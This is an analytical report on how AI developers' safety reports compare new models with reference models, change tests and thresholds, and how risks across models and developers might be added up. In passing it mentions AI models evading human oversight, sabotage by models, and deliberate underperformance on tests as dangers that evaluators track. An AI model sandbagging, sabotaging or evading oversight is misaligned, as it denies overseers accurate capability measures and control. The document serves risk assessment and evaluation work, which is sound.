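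Based on this comparison, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same level of biological safeguards as Opus 4.8. Fable 5, the more heavily filtered version of Mythos 5, had stronger ones. Mowshowitz asks why Fable 5 needs stronger safeguards if Opus 5 doesn't.

Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the new model "differed only modestly" from Mythos 5.1 across the chemical and biological tests. Anthropic gave it the same expanded biological safeguards as Fable. The company had judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2, and it noted that Opus 5.5 had not improved on several of the weaknesses behind that judgment.

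This is better evidence than the modest overall difference, because each weakness is a reason the model falls short of the threshold, and evaluators can check whether it is still there. A modest difference can be in either direction, and it is reassuring only if the reference model was well below the threshold. The word "several" leaves open whether Opus 5.5 had overcome other weaknesses.

The choice of comparison model also affects how large an advance sounds. Anthropic's launch announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), calls the model "a major step up from Opus 5". Both this and the biological summary's description can be correct, since the announcement is about general performance and compares Opus 5.5 with an older, weaker model. But someone who read only the biological summary would not learn how much Opus 5.5 had improved on Opus 5 in two months.

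### Hacking, where the policy has no threshold

Anthropic's statements that a model is behind Mythos offer less assurance for hacking, because its policy sets no hacking level that Mythos itself had to stay below. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, notes that the February 2026 rewrite of the policy removed its references to cyber operations. Before that, the policy had listed hacking only as a capability under "active assessment".

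ExploitBench tests whether models can exploit known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and awards up to 16 points for the abilities they demonstrate along the way. Anthropic reported scores of 5.45 for Opus 4.8 and 9.90 for Mythos Preview in May, then 10.14 for Opus 5 and 10.80 for Mythos 5 in July. Both times, it could truthfully write that the new Opus model was weaker at hacking than its strongest model. But Opus 5 scored higher than Mythos Preview, which Opus 4.8 had trailed by 4.45 points.

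The number of complete, working exploits rose even faster, from 2 for Opus 4.8 to 99 for Opus 5. Anthropic ran three trials per flaw in May and five in July, but this probably explains little of the rise in points, as Opus 4.8 scored 5.56 when retested. The July card lists the results for both models in the same table, so a careful reader could see the jump, but the executive summary says only that Opus 5 was between Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5.

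Gains in percentage points can also mislead when scores are low. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 produced a full working exploit in 1.2% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. That gain of less than eight points is below the 10-point limit in the invented example, but the number of working exploits per 250 attempts rose from 3 to 22. Mythos Preview, the reference model, succeeded in 70.8% of attempts, so both figures look small in comparison. In its summary, Anthropic describes Opus 4.8 as somewhat more capable than Opus 4.7 on most of its hacking tests.

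Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the reference model, describes a "striking leap" in benchmark scores, so a later model can improve a great deal and still trail it. Anthropic later called Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 its strongest released models for hacking, with Mythos 5.1 substantially ahead of Opus 5 on almost all the tests it reported. Then Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in Anthropic's September card. In less than four months, the Opus line had gone from far behind the company's best model to level with it, even though the best model had also improved in that time. The reference has since changed again, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) introduces Mythos 5.2 as the world's most powerful model.

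### A weaker model can still add risk

Even when a new model is weaker than the reference, releasing it can increase the overall risk, because more people may be able to use it. Opus 4.8, unlike Mythos Preview, was open to general access. In its misalignment assessment, Anthropic therefore also considered whether Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in major governments. It concluded that neither danger significantly raised the overall risk.

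Price and speed also matter when comparing a model with an earlier one. Mowshowitz accepts the reasoning that Opus 5 is about as capable as Mythos 5 and therefore doesn't cross thresholds that Mythos 5 didn't cross, provided someone has confirmed that halving the price and raising the speed doesn't change the conclusion. An attacker who can afford twice as many attempts may succeed more often, even if the model is no better on any single attempt.

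A developer can deal with some of this by reporting two comparisons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model released in June, reports that Sonnet 5 does not advance the company's frontier and that the model's alignment risk is very low but higher than for earlier Sonnet models. Sonnet users can see from the second comparison that their own risk has gone up. The Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cards similarly give both a level and a fixed reference point, rating the risk from misaligned models as very low but higher than before Mythos Preview.

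### When the reference is a competitor's model

A developer can also argue that a competitor has already released an equally dangerous model. R&D World's *How Opus 4.8 compares to Claude Mythos and GPT 5.5* collects scores that could support this argument. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in open-source software, Mythos Preview scored 83.1%, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% and Opus 4.8 scored 78.8%. By these scores alone, Opus 4.8 added no capability that GPT-5.5 didn't already have.

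Such numbers are weak evidence for a claim about marginal risk. R&D World warns that models are not always tested with the same version of a test or the same surrounding software. Safeguards can also matter much more than a few points of capability. With its safeguards on, Opus 4.8 reproduced only 1.0% of the flaws, according to Anthropic. An attacker's gain from a release depends on what the new model will do for customers and what the competitor's model already does for them.

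There is still a good argument for looking at marginal risk. A company deciding whether to release a model controls only the difference that model makes. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, holding back another does little to stop them and deprives defenders and ordinary users of a useful tool. The company can't tell from a high overall risk whether this particular release would make things worse.

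But companies can leapfrog one another. Suppose company A releases a model that scores 30% on a test of some dangerous capability. B follows with 35%, A with 40%, and so on. Each time, the company can truthfully write that its model is only five points ahead of what is already available. After eight more releases the score is 80%. The arithmetic is the same as with the six models, but now neither company is responsible for the whole series. The argument also assumes that the competitor would have released its model anyway, although B might have waited if A had.

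What is already available can also change. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, or filter it more strictly, but it can't recall a model that people have downloaded. The claim that a release adds little is therefore more convincing when the release is compared with a downloadable model than with a competitor's hosted service.

Companies also have a motive to find that each increase is small. Williams and Freund explain how this could have worked at Anthropic. The company's first policy, from 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was racing towards catastrophe. The second version was broader, saying Anthropic might lower its own protections if another developer had passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic said it would also argue for regulation to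 the US government.

Anthropic had also implied that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund argue that if it had kept that promise and then used the exception to release a model anyway, it would have had an incentive to claim that the marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They see this as one reason it was better to drop the promise and explain the decision openly. They don't accuse Anthropic of having acted on this incentive.

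Dropping the promise removes that incentive, but others remain. A company that finds only a small increase can often skip expensive tests, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, and can release the model sooner. Williams and Freund report that under the new policy, Anthropic assesses both overall and marginal risk in its company-wide risk reports. If it decides to go ahead partly because the marginal risk is small, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must approve the report. The approval requirement makes that argument harder to use casually, but Williams and Freund also note that the system still relies largely on Anthropic's own reporting.

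### What fixed levels showed at OpenAI

OpenAI's 2026 ratings for hacking are one series that did show the climb. The company's Preparedness Framework defines each level by what a model can do, regardless of what earlier models could do. "High", the level below "Critical", means roughly that a model can automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful security flaws.

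In its February 2026 system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI treated a model as High for hacking at launch for the first time, as a precaution. It rated the GPT-5.6 models High that summer and Astra Critical on 1 September. Readers can tell from these ratings alone that OpenAI's models went up a whole level in about seven months. If OpenAI had only compared each model with the one before it, readers would have had to add up the steps themselves.

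Fixed levels also let a developer be cautious in a way that comparisons don't. In August, for example, OpenAI warned that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. If it had said only that Astra was much better at hacking than GPT-5.6, readers would not have known whether Astra needed stronger safeguards.

However, a scale with two levels is coarse. A model that barely counts as High gets the same rating as one that is almost Critical, so the ratings show none of the progress between February and August. The seven months also separate two decisions by OpenAI, one of them precautionary, and the models' abilities may have reached the two levels at a different pace. To follow changes within a level, readers would also need each model's scores on a test that OpenAI had kept unchanged.

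## Tests and thresholds that change between reports

Developers often have good reasons to change a test between reports, even though this can break the series of scores that readers need.

### What has to stay the same

Two models' scores are comparable if the testers kept five things fixed:

- the tasks, or at least their difficulty
- the scoring, including the answer format, the grader and the definition of success
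- the elicitation, including the prompts, tools, number of attempts and computing budget
- the safeguards, which should be on for both models or off for both
- the type of checkpoint (a saved version of a model), because an early checkpoint can be weaker than the version customers get

In an invented example, model A knows the answers to 45% of a set of laboratory questions, and its successor, model B, knows 55%. The true gain is 10 points, but readers will see something else if the developer tests the two models differently:

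| How the developer tests them | Model A | Model B | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both write out their answers, safeguards off | 45% | 55% | +10 points |
| Same, but B's safeguards are on and it refuses a fifth of the questions | 45% | 44% | −1 point |
| A writes out its answers, B takes a multiple-choice version | 45% | 66% | +21 points |
| A takes the multiple-choice version, B writes out its answers | 59% | 55% | −4 points |

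The multiple-choice figures assume four options per question and a model that guesses whenever it doesn't know the answer. Model A then gets 45% plus a quarter of the other 55%. The gain shrinks from 10 points to 7.5 even if both models take the multiple-choice version, because lucky guesses help the weaker model more.

OpenAI's April 2025 report on o3 used the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory procedures. OpenAI had models pick one correct answer from a list, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models in its recommended format, in which a model has to find every correct answer. There, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, according to *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations*. OpenAI had tested both models in the same format, but that format was easier and may have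 been saturated. OpenAI couldn't have followed SecureBio's recommendation, which came out after the o3 report. The two versions of the test also had slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

Changing the grader can also have a large effect on scores. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had three experts and an automated judge score models' answers to dangerous chemical and biological requests. The judge's ranking was broadly similar to the experts', but its harm scores were 18.4 points higher on a 100-point scale. If a developer switched from these experts to this judge between reports, an unchanged model could seem much more dangerous.

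The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes in *Frontier Capability Assessments* how its members try to avoid such problems. The good practices it lists include prompting all models in the same way, testing them at comparable stages of development, and checking whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance.

But keeping the elicitation fixed may lead developers to underestimate a new model, because it may need new tools to reach its upper limit. If they use new tools, though, readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the tools. A developer can avoid both problems by testing the new model twice, once with the old setup and once with the best one available, and publishing both scores.

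### What STREAM asks developers to report

STREAM, the reporting standard from August 2025, would let readers check most of these conditions. McCaslin and colleagues wrote its 28 criteria after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The criteria apply to chemistry and biology benchmarks, which are standardised sets of questions or tasks, but not to uplift studies or red-teaming.

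| Area | What the developer should report | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | Who might misuse the model, an example question, and which scores would point to or rule out a danger | Readers can judge whether the test is relevant |
| Construction and scoring | The number and format of questions, how graders worked, and any change to the designer's method | Format and scoring can change a result a great deal |
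| Elicitation | The exact model version, active safeguards, prompts, tools and computing budget | A low score may come from weak testing |
| Performance | Average or best scores, margins of error, number of runs, and results under other conditions | Some differences are just noise |
| Baseline | Human scores, or a reason for leaving them out and another point of comparison | A percentage means little by itself |
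| Interpretation | The conclusion, what would have changed it, a forecast, the time staff had to review the results, and any disagreements | Developers can't easily move the goalposts afterwards |

A report gets one point, half a point or none for each criterion. McCaslin and colleagues grade only the reporting, so a developer could get full marks for thoroughly describing a bad test.

They also grade each document by itself, with no credit for details published elsewhere, so that important information isn't overlooked. A short addendum that relies on an older system card for the test conditions would therefore score badly. But none of the 28 criteria requires a developer to repeat a test from its previous report or to list what it has changed since then, so two reports could both get full marks with no test in common.

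Under one criterion, developers should predict how much better the model might perform within three to six months as people find better prompts and tools. For full marks, they must also estimate when a model in the same family might reach an important threshold. Readers can check these forecasts when the next report comes out, which helps them connect the two reports.

### What the reports left out

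In October 2025, three of the people who wrote STREAM published a comparison of model reports with the standard. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were from spring 2025 and were among the most detailed at the time. For most tests, two of the researchers graded the report independently, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object.

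The results cover 23 criteria, because some of STREAM's 28 apply only to certain kinds of test. Each of 16 criteria was met at least partly by one or more reports, and eight of those were met in full by one or more. No report met the other seven. None printed an example question, described the elicitation in full, or specified which results would have led to a different conclusion.

The quality of reporting also varied from test to test. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's highest count for any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. All three companies used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but only Google gave margins of error for its results, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores.

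Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results in chemistry and biology only with those of earlier Gemini models. When the researchers added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three. On the virology test, the experts had taken the harder format, so the comparison favors the model. Human scores are a useful baseline across a series of models because they don't rise with each release.

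This is a small sample, and the researchers were applying their own standard to reports published before it existed. They thought reporting had become more detailed over time, so the gaps may have narrowed since. Two brief searches found no published application of STREAM to a 2026 report. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its varied outside testing. A broad set of tests helps find dangers, but that ranking doesn't show whether OpenAI's scores are comparable from one model to the next.

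### When a test stops registering gains

Even a developer that wants to keep a test unchanged may have to replace it because of saturation. Item response theory, a statistical method that Jin and colleagues use to measure models' knowledge, helps explain why. In its simplest form, the chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

where θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance. If its ability rises by one unit, the chance goes up to 73%. But if the model starts three units above the question's difficulty, the same improvement only raises its chance from 95% to 98%. A developer could truthfully report a gain of three points on an old test even if the model had improved as much as one that gained 23 points earlier.

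Scores can also level off well below 100% because some questions have wrong or ambiguous official answers. McCaslin and colleagues cite signs of this in three widely used sets of biology questions.

By 2026, leading models had also exceeded the usual human baselines. In April, SecureBio tested two pre-release checkpoints of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters off. The checkpoints beat every expert human score on SecureBio's fixed question sets. Their results on longer, agentic tasks were also strong but less conclusive.

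Once every new model passes a test, the test can no longer rule out a danger, though its scores may still show which of two models knows more. A model that fails easy questions about laboratory work probably can't guide a novice through a difficult procedure, but passing them doesn't show whether it can, so the developer needs other evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum describes how developers can move from benchmark comparisons to tests of "bottleneck" skills, which experts consider necessary for causing serious harm. If the model has those skills, developers can simulate a large part of an attack, for example in an uplift study with novices. Evidence from these tests is usually more expensive and harder to repeat than benchmark results.

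Some companies also survey their own staff about a model's abilities. When it assessed whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could automate AI research, Anthropic used an internal survey alongside coding and research tests, according to the Future of Life Institute. A survey can capture things a benchmark misses, such as whether people trust the model with their work. But different people may answer the next survey, and the same people may expect more after six months with a good model. To make the results comparable, the company could ask the same people the same questions about the old and new models at the same time.

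Expert judgement is similarly hard to compare across reports. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* calls its estimates of harm from attack scenarios "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes "holistic" assessments of automated AI research and loss of control, which weigh many kinds of evidence together. According to thezvi, all the leading developers are moving towards holistic assessment, which works only if a company has a strong safety culture.

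A developer can make expert judgement more comparable by asking the experts before the test which scores would worry them. McCaslin and colleagues suggest asking over several structured rounds. The developer can then apply the same thresholds to later models until it replaces the test.

### Two anchor tests from outside the companies

Outside organisations can run anchor tests on models from several developers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has built a simulated network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. If it gives every model the same tools and computing budget, readers can compare how many steps each one completes. The steps vary in difficulty, so a model that completes 16 isn't necessarily twice as capable as one that completes eight. Once models regularly finish the whole attack, the test can only show whether they have become cheaper, faster or more reliable.

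METR's "time horizon" puts tasks of very different difficulty on a single scale. METR records how long skilled people take to complete each task, and most of the tasks involve software. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

METR has corrected even this series, lowering some of its estimates by up to 20% in March 2026. Suppose the correction cut an old model's horizon from ten hours to eight, and a new model then scores ten hours under the corrected method. The new model's horizon is 25% longer, but a reader who takes the old model's figure from a February report will see no change. METR can recalculate the whole series, but it can't update the figures that developers have already copied into their own reports.

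METR also considers estimates above about 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. When a model completes nearly all the tasks, the results provide little evidence about where it would start to fail. Two successive models could both get "at least 16 hours" even if one was far ahead of the other.

Neither series measures help with biological weapons. That gap is harder to fill, because a public set of realistic questions could itself be dangerous.

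### When the threshold changes

A developer may keep the same tests but change the thresholds it compares the results with. In version 3.0 of its safety framework, from February 2026, Anthropic dropped the entries for radiological and nuclear weapons and for cyber operations but kept those for chemical and biological weapons.

This removed little of substance for hacking, because the policy had set no threshold for it. The effect on nuclear and radiological testing is harder to judge. The weapons tests that the Future of Life Institute lists for Claude Sonnet 4.5 were all biological, so Anthropic's published testing was already narrower than its policy. But if a later system card contains nothing on nuclear weapons, readers can't tell whether Anthropic tested for that danger and found none, or didn't test for it.

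Anthropic has changed its thresholds for automated AI research and for novel chemical and biological weapons (CB-2). The new CB-2 wording could also mislead readers. If it is harder to meet, a later model could fall short of it even though it would have met the old one. Someone who read "does not meet CB-2" in both reports wouldn't know that the later model would have met the earlier threshold. Anthropic could fix this by judging at least one model under both wordings and publishing both verdicts.

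Google's thresholds have changed too. Google DeepMind (2025) sharpened its definitions of "Critical Capability Levels" in September 2025, and in April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" below them in some areas. The new levels lead to an assessment and safeguards once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical, as frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, explains. This gives Google an earlier warning, which is an improvement, but it also makes the 2025 and 2026 verdicts harder to compare:

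| Area | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Gemini 4 Argon, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and similar weapons | Below the alert threshold for the critical level | Google can't rule out that the model is approaching the critical level for biology |
| Help with hacking | Past the alert threshold, critical level not reached | Google can't rule out that the model is approaching the critical level |
| Evading human oversight | Two "Instrumental Reasoning" levels not reached | Google can't rule out that the model is approaching a tracked "Stealth and Situational Awareness" level |

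The 2025 verdicts come from the Future of Life Institute's summary. The Argon verdicts apply to the model without safeguards and come from Google's executive summary, which thezvi quotes.

Google's concern about biology has clearly grown. For hacking, readers can't tell how much worse "approaching" the critical level is than being past its alert threshold. The 2026 level for evading oversight has a different name and status, so readers can't use the two verdicts to measure how much the model's abilities have changed. They would need both models' scores on the same tests.

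### The dispute over Gemini 4 Argon

According to thezvi, the executive summary of Google's Argon report compares Argon with two different models, which fits the complaint that Google switched between them in Argon's favour. Google reports that Argon is better than Gemini 3.1 Pro at refusing to produce sexual images of children. Right after the results on prompt injection (hidden instructions that try to hijack a model), it reports that Argon beats Gemini 3.8 Flash on all tests.

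This doesn't show why Google used both older models. It may have had an innocent reason, such as having run some tests on only one of them. The complaint would be much stronger if the model Google left out of a comparison had done better than Argon on that measure. To check, readers need scores for both older models on every measure, starting with sycophancy.

Google's earlier reports are of limited help. According to thezvi in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Google ran its frontier safety tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro but published only a short summary of the results.

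A weak reference model makes a new model look less sycophantic, but on dangerous-capability tests it makes the increase in danger look larger. Google's summary openly reports "a significant step up in capability" in these domains compared with previous Gemini models. So even if thezvi is right about sycophancy, the comparison would flatter the new model but not hide a rise in dangerous capability.

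### Connecting old scores to new ones

When a developer replaces a test, it can connect the two series by running some old models on the new test. A bridge table lists the results of both tests side by side. In this invented example, the developer introduces a harder test with model 4:

| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | – |
| 2 | 70% | 12% (rerun) |
| 3 | 92% | 25% (rerun) |
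| 4 | 96% | 45% |
| 5 | – | 62% |

If each report gave results only for the developer's current test, readers would see 92% for model 3 on the old test and 45% for model 4 on the new one, and could not tell whether the model had improved. The bridge table shows that model 4 scored 20 points higher than model 3 on the new test, but only four points higher on the old test, which was saturated.

Developers should run at least two old models on both the old test and the new one. With only one model, readers have a starting point on the new scale but can't see how gains on one test correspond to gains on the other. Even with two, readers shouldn't convert scores by a simple formula, because the relationship between the scores changes near the top of the old test.

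Jin and colleagues tested 12 commercial models, released over 41 months, under a single protocol. They found that hazardous knowledge rose within every model family, while resistance to misuse changed differently from family to family. They couldn't have learned this from the developers' own reports, which use different tests and scales.

However, the tests used the models as the companies were serving them at the time, and a company can change its filters long after a release. In the most extreme case, the service silently dropped 78.6% of requests. Outsiders who rerun an old model this way may learn more about the current filters than about what the model could do at launch.

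They also can't rerun a model that the developer has retired. The developer can still rerun it if it keeps a record of the prompts and tools and a saved copy of the model, preferably one without safeguards. The reruns are easiest to do when the developer introduces the new test, while the old setup still works.

The longer a developer uses the same anchor test, the more likely its questions are to leak into training data. If a model would normally get half the questions right but has memorised the answers to a fifth of them, its score rises from 50% to 60%, and readers see a gain in ability that didn't happen. Developers can reduce this risk by keeping the questions private, occasionally checking the scores against fresh questions of similar difficulty, or leaving the questions with an outside evaluator. SecureBio, for example, publishes the principles it follows in every assessment, which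 gives readers some basis for trusting results from questions they can't see.

A small anchor test is cheaper to run but can miss real gains. When scores are around 50%, an unpaired comparison needs a difference of about 20 percentage points to be statistically significant with 50 questions, and about 10 with 200.

A developer can't rely on anchor tests alone, because an old test may miss a new kind of ability. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a model that gains an ability useful in laboratory work but scores below the best models on general benchmarks. Evaluators may then need a new test with no earlier results. They can run it on the previous model too, even if they expect a score of zero, so that the next report has a baseline.

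## Adding up risk across models, capabilities and developers

Even if every model had comparable scores, readers would have to work out the total risk. Environmental regulators have a similar problem, because people take in many chemicals at once but most safety limits apply to one chemical at a time.

### How environmental regulators do it

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) uses cumulative risk assessment to analyse, and if possible quantify, the combined risks to health or the environment from several chemicals or other stressors. In 1996 Congress required such assessments for pesticides that harm the body in the same way. The agency extended the idea to its other major assessments in 1997 and published a framework in 2003, which it describes as neither a procedural guide nor a regulatory requirement. EPA's *Guidelines for Cumulative Risk Assessment Planning and Problem Formulation*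 (2025), which replaced the 1997 planning guidance, are also optional and leave the choice of analytical method open.

For chemicals that act alike, the arithmetic can be simple. Assessors divide each exposure by the level considered safe for that chemical and add up the results:

HI = E₁/L₁ + E₂/L₂ + … + Eₙ/Lₙ

The hazard index (HI) is the sum of each chemical's exposure (E) divided by its safe level (L). If someone takes in three similar pesticides, each at 40% of its safe level, each exposure is acceptable on its own. But the index is 1.2, above the usual limit of 1.

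Chemicals that act by different mechanisms can still belong in one assessment if they cause the same harm. EPA's example is lead, methylmercury and polychlorinated biphenyls, which all contribute to lower IQ in children.

Assessors start by mapping how each source could lead to the harm. They set minor sources aside on a watch list, then study the main ones singly, then together, and finally with their interactions, since two chemicals can strengthen or weaken each other's effects. Some of these steps would work for AI models and some wouldn't:

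| Step | Does it transfer to AI models? |
|---|---|
| Start from one harm and list everything that contributes to it | Yes. The list for one kind of attack could include models from several developers |
| Make a rough, cautious estimate and refine it only if the result is worrying | Yes, although a cautious estimate of a catastrophic risk will rarely be reassuring |
| Study sources singly, then together, then with interactions | Yes, but there is little evidence on interactions |
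| Measure exposure | Partly. Developers can monitor the models they host, but not the ones people have downloaded |
| Add up doses of similar substances | No. An AI model's help has no unit like the milligram |
| Predict harm from dose | No. There have been too few incidents, and attackers change their methods when something blocks them, which chemicals don't |

EPA staff first ask whether a cumulative assessment suits the decision and whether they have enough data, methods and time for one. For AI, a cumulative assessment suits the question, but the data are missing. A qualitative assessment can still help, and EPA allows one when numbers aren't available. Even for chemicals, the agency reports few assessments that combine substances with different toxic effects or include stressors such as poor nutrition.

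### Ten models at half a percent

If several risks are independent, the chance of at least one event is

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

where p₁ is the chance that the first model causes an event, and so on. Each bracket is the chance that one model causes no event, and multiplying them gives the chance that none of them does. For ten models at 0.5% a year each, P is 1 − 0.995¹⁰, or about 4.9%.

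But if all ten models rely on one safeguard and can fail only when it fails, the chance of at least one event stays at 0.5%. If half of each model's risk comes from the shared safeguard and half from its own weaknesses, the total is about 2.7%. If we don't know how the risks depend on one another, the chance could be anywhere from 0.5%, the largest single risk, to 5%, the sum of all ten.

On average, the ten models have 0.05 failures a year between them, whether they fail independently or share a safeguard. Independent models usually fail one at a time, while models that share a safeguard all fail together, so sharing a safeguard makes events rarer but a very bad event more likely. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that AI agents in finance tend to fail together when they are built on the same base model, so a firm should add up their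 possible losses in full and not assume that some agents will do well while others do badly.

AI developers do share safeguards between models. Anthropic's filter lapse with contractor chats, for example, affected several models at once.

When one model replaces another, each adds risk only for the part of the year it is available. If a model with a yearly risk of 0.8% replaces one with a yearly risk of 0.5% halfway through the year, the total for that year is about 0.65%, not 1.3%. This assumes that nobody can use the old model after the switch, which a developer can't ensure if people have downloaded it.

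The period matters too. A developer that always has exactly one model in service, at 0.5% a year, reaches 4.9% after ten years.

### Why nobody has reliable numbers

No developer can yet estimate p well. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives several reasons. There is little data from past incidents, so estimates depend on modelling and expert judgement, which are less reliable. The worst events are rare, and some may be of a kind nobody has thought of. Researchers also have a poor understanding of how AI systems work and why they fail. Finally, the relevant information is divided between companies, which know what their models can do and how people use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might attack and what is vulnerable.

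*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes how analysts could estimate the risk from AI-assisted attacks. They break an attack into factors, such as the chance that each necessary tactic succeeds and the damage from a successful attack. They estimate the risk from attackers who make little or no use of AI, then ask experts how much a given result, such as a benchmark score, should change each factor. Finally, they run a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeatedly draws values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of possible risks instead of a single figure.

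Such a distribution can be very wide. For example, a risk might be the product of four factors, and the experts could be off by a factor of three either way on each. If the errors are independent and roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent range for the product is a factor of 3^√4, or nine, either way. A best guess of 0.5% would then have a range of 0.06% to 4.5%.

Developers mostly describe risk in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, rates the risk from automated research as "very low". It rates the risks from sabotage by AI models and from the production of known chemical or biological weapons as "very low but not negligible", and the risk from novel chemical or biological weapons as low, with substantial uncertainty.

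These labels put the risks in a rough order, but a risk can grow tenfold and keep its label. Readers also can't add up the risks from their labels. If "very low" covers anything up to 1% a year, ten independent risks with that label could total as much as 9.6%. If it means one in 100,000, the total is only one in 10,000.

Even if each risk had a probability, the risk from sabotage couldn't just be added to the others, because sabotage does harm partly by making other catastrophes more likely. Anthropic gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of another catastrophe by at least half. An increase of half would add one percentage point if the catastrophe had a 2% chance, but only a tenth of a point if it had a 0.2% chance. Readers can't do this calculation if they have only a separate label for each risk.

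### Several models in service at once

Risks overlap when models do the same thing for the same people. If a novice already uses a developer's best model, a slightly weaker one from the same developer may add almost no risk, so treating the two models' risks as independent would overstate the total.

A person refused by one model can sometimes get help from another. If each of three models wrongly answers 2% of a given type of dangerous request, and their mistakes are independent, a person who tries all three gets an answer 5.9% of the time. If all three wrongly answer the same requests, the figure stays at 2%. A person may also succeed by dividing a task between models when one model alone would not be enough. Developers that test each model separately do not measure either effect.

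The total can also change without a new release, simply because more people or systems come to rely on a model. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a score that takes this into account:

ECAR = C × A × R

A model's "effective compute-at-risk" (ECAR) score is C × A × R. C is the effective compute used to train the model, A is its autonomy, and R is its reach, the share of systems and users it could affect if it were misaligned. A and R run from 0 to 1. If C is 100 units, A is 0.5 and R is 0.2, the score is 10. If the developer then connects the model to twice as many systems, the score rises to 20, although the model is the same and no new system card is due. The proposal therefore has a coordinator rescore a model whenever its reach changes. It also sets a minimum R for highly capable models, so that keeping one in an isolated environment doesn't reduce its score to zero.

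The score works poorly as a running total because A and R are measured relative to the sector's most autonomous and most widely deployed models. If every model became twice as autonomous, no value of A would change. To track growth over several years, the coordinator would also need a fixed reference point.

### Capabilities that matter together

Model reports usually have separate chapters for separate capabilities, but an attacker may need several of them for one attack. Let's say a cyberattack succeeds only if the model both finds a usable flaw and carries out a long plan without losing track, and that these chances are independent:

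| Model | Finds a flaw | Completes the plan | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 30% | 30% | 9% |
| Better at hacking only | 60% | 30% | 18% |
| Better at planning only | 30% | 60% | 18% |
| Better at both | 60% | 60% | 36% |

Together, the two improvements raise the figure to 36%, nine points more than the 27% expected from adding their separate gains of nine points each. The extra nine points come from the combination, so if the hacking and planning chapters each hold the other ability constant, neither chapter includes them.

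A developer can avoid this by defining some thresholds as combinations of factors. Anthropic has a threshold for misaligned AI that covers systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking combines hacking skill with autonomy.

Joint thresholds are harder to test, and developers can't define one for every possible combination. Koessler and colleagues suggest working backwards from harm, as environmental assessors can. The developer decides how much risk is acceptable, maps how capabilities could lead to harm, and looks for the capability levels at which the risk exceeds that limit. In the table, if the limit is 20%, a model that completes 30% of its plans may find flaws up to 67% of the time, but one that completes 60% must find them less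 than about 33% of the time. The right hacking threshold depends on how well the model plans, so a fixed one will be too strict for some models or too loose for others.

### Several developers, each within its own limit

If four developers each accept a 2% yearly risk of some catastrophe and the risks are independent, the public faces a yearly risk of about 7.8%, even though none of the four has exceeded its limit or published anything false.

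Anthropic accepts in its policy that overall catastrophic risk depends on several developers. In its February risk report, it therefore discusses both its own marginal risk, measured against other developers' systems, and what it calls "absolute" risk, which is the risk across the industry if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's.

Neither of these is the actual industry total. The "absolute" figure helps judge whether Anthropic's practices would be good enough as a general standard. But if a competitor has weaker safeguards, the actual total may be much higher, and Anthropic can't calculate it without that company's internal information.

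Marginal risks don't reliably add up to the total either. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of success without AI and a 5% chance with model A, model B or both. Each model adds nothing if the other is already available. Both companies can therefore correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though their models together add four percentage points. Courts have faced the same problem when two fires merged and destroyed a house that either would have burned down alone. Koessler and colleagues discuss a "but-for" test, based on whether the harm would have happened without the model. Applying it to this example would clear both companies.

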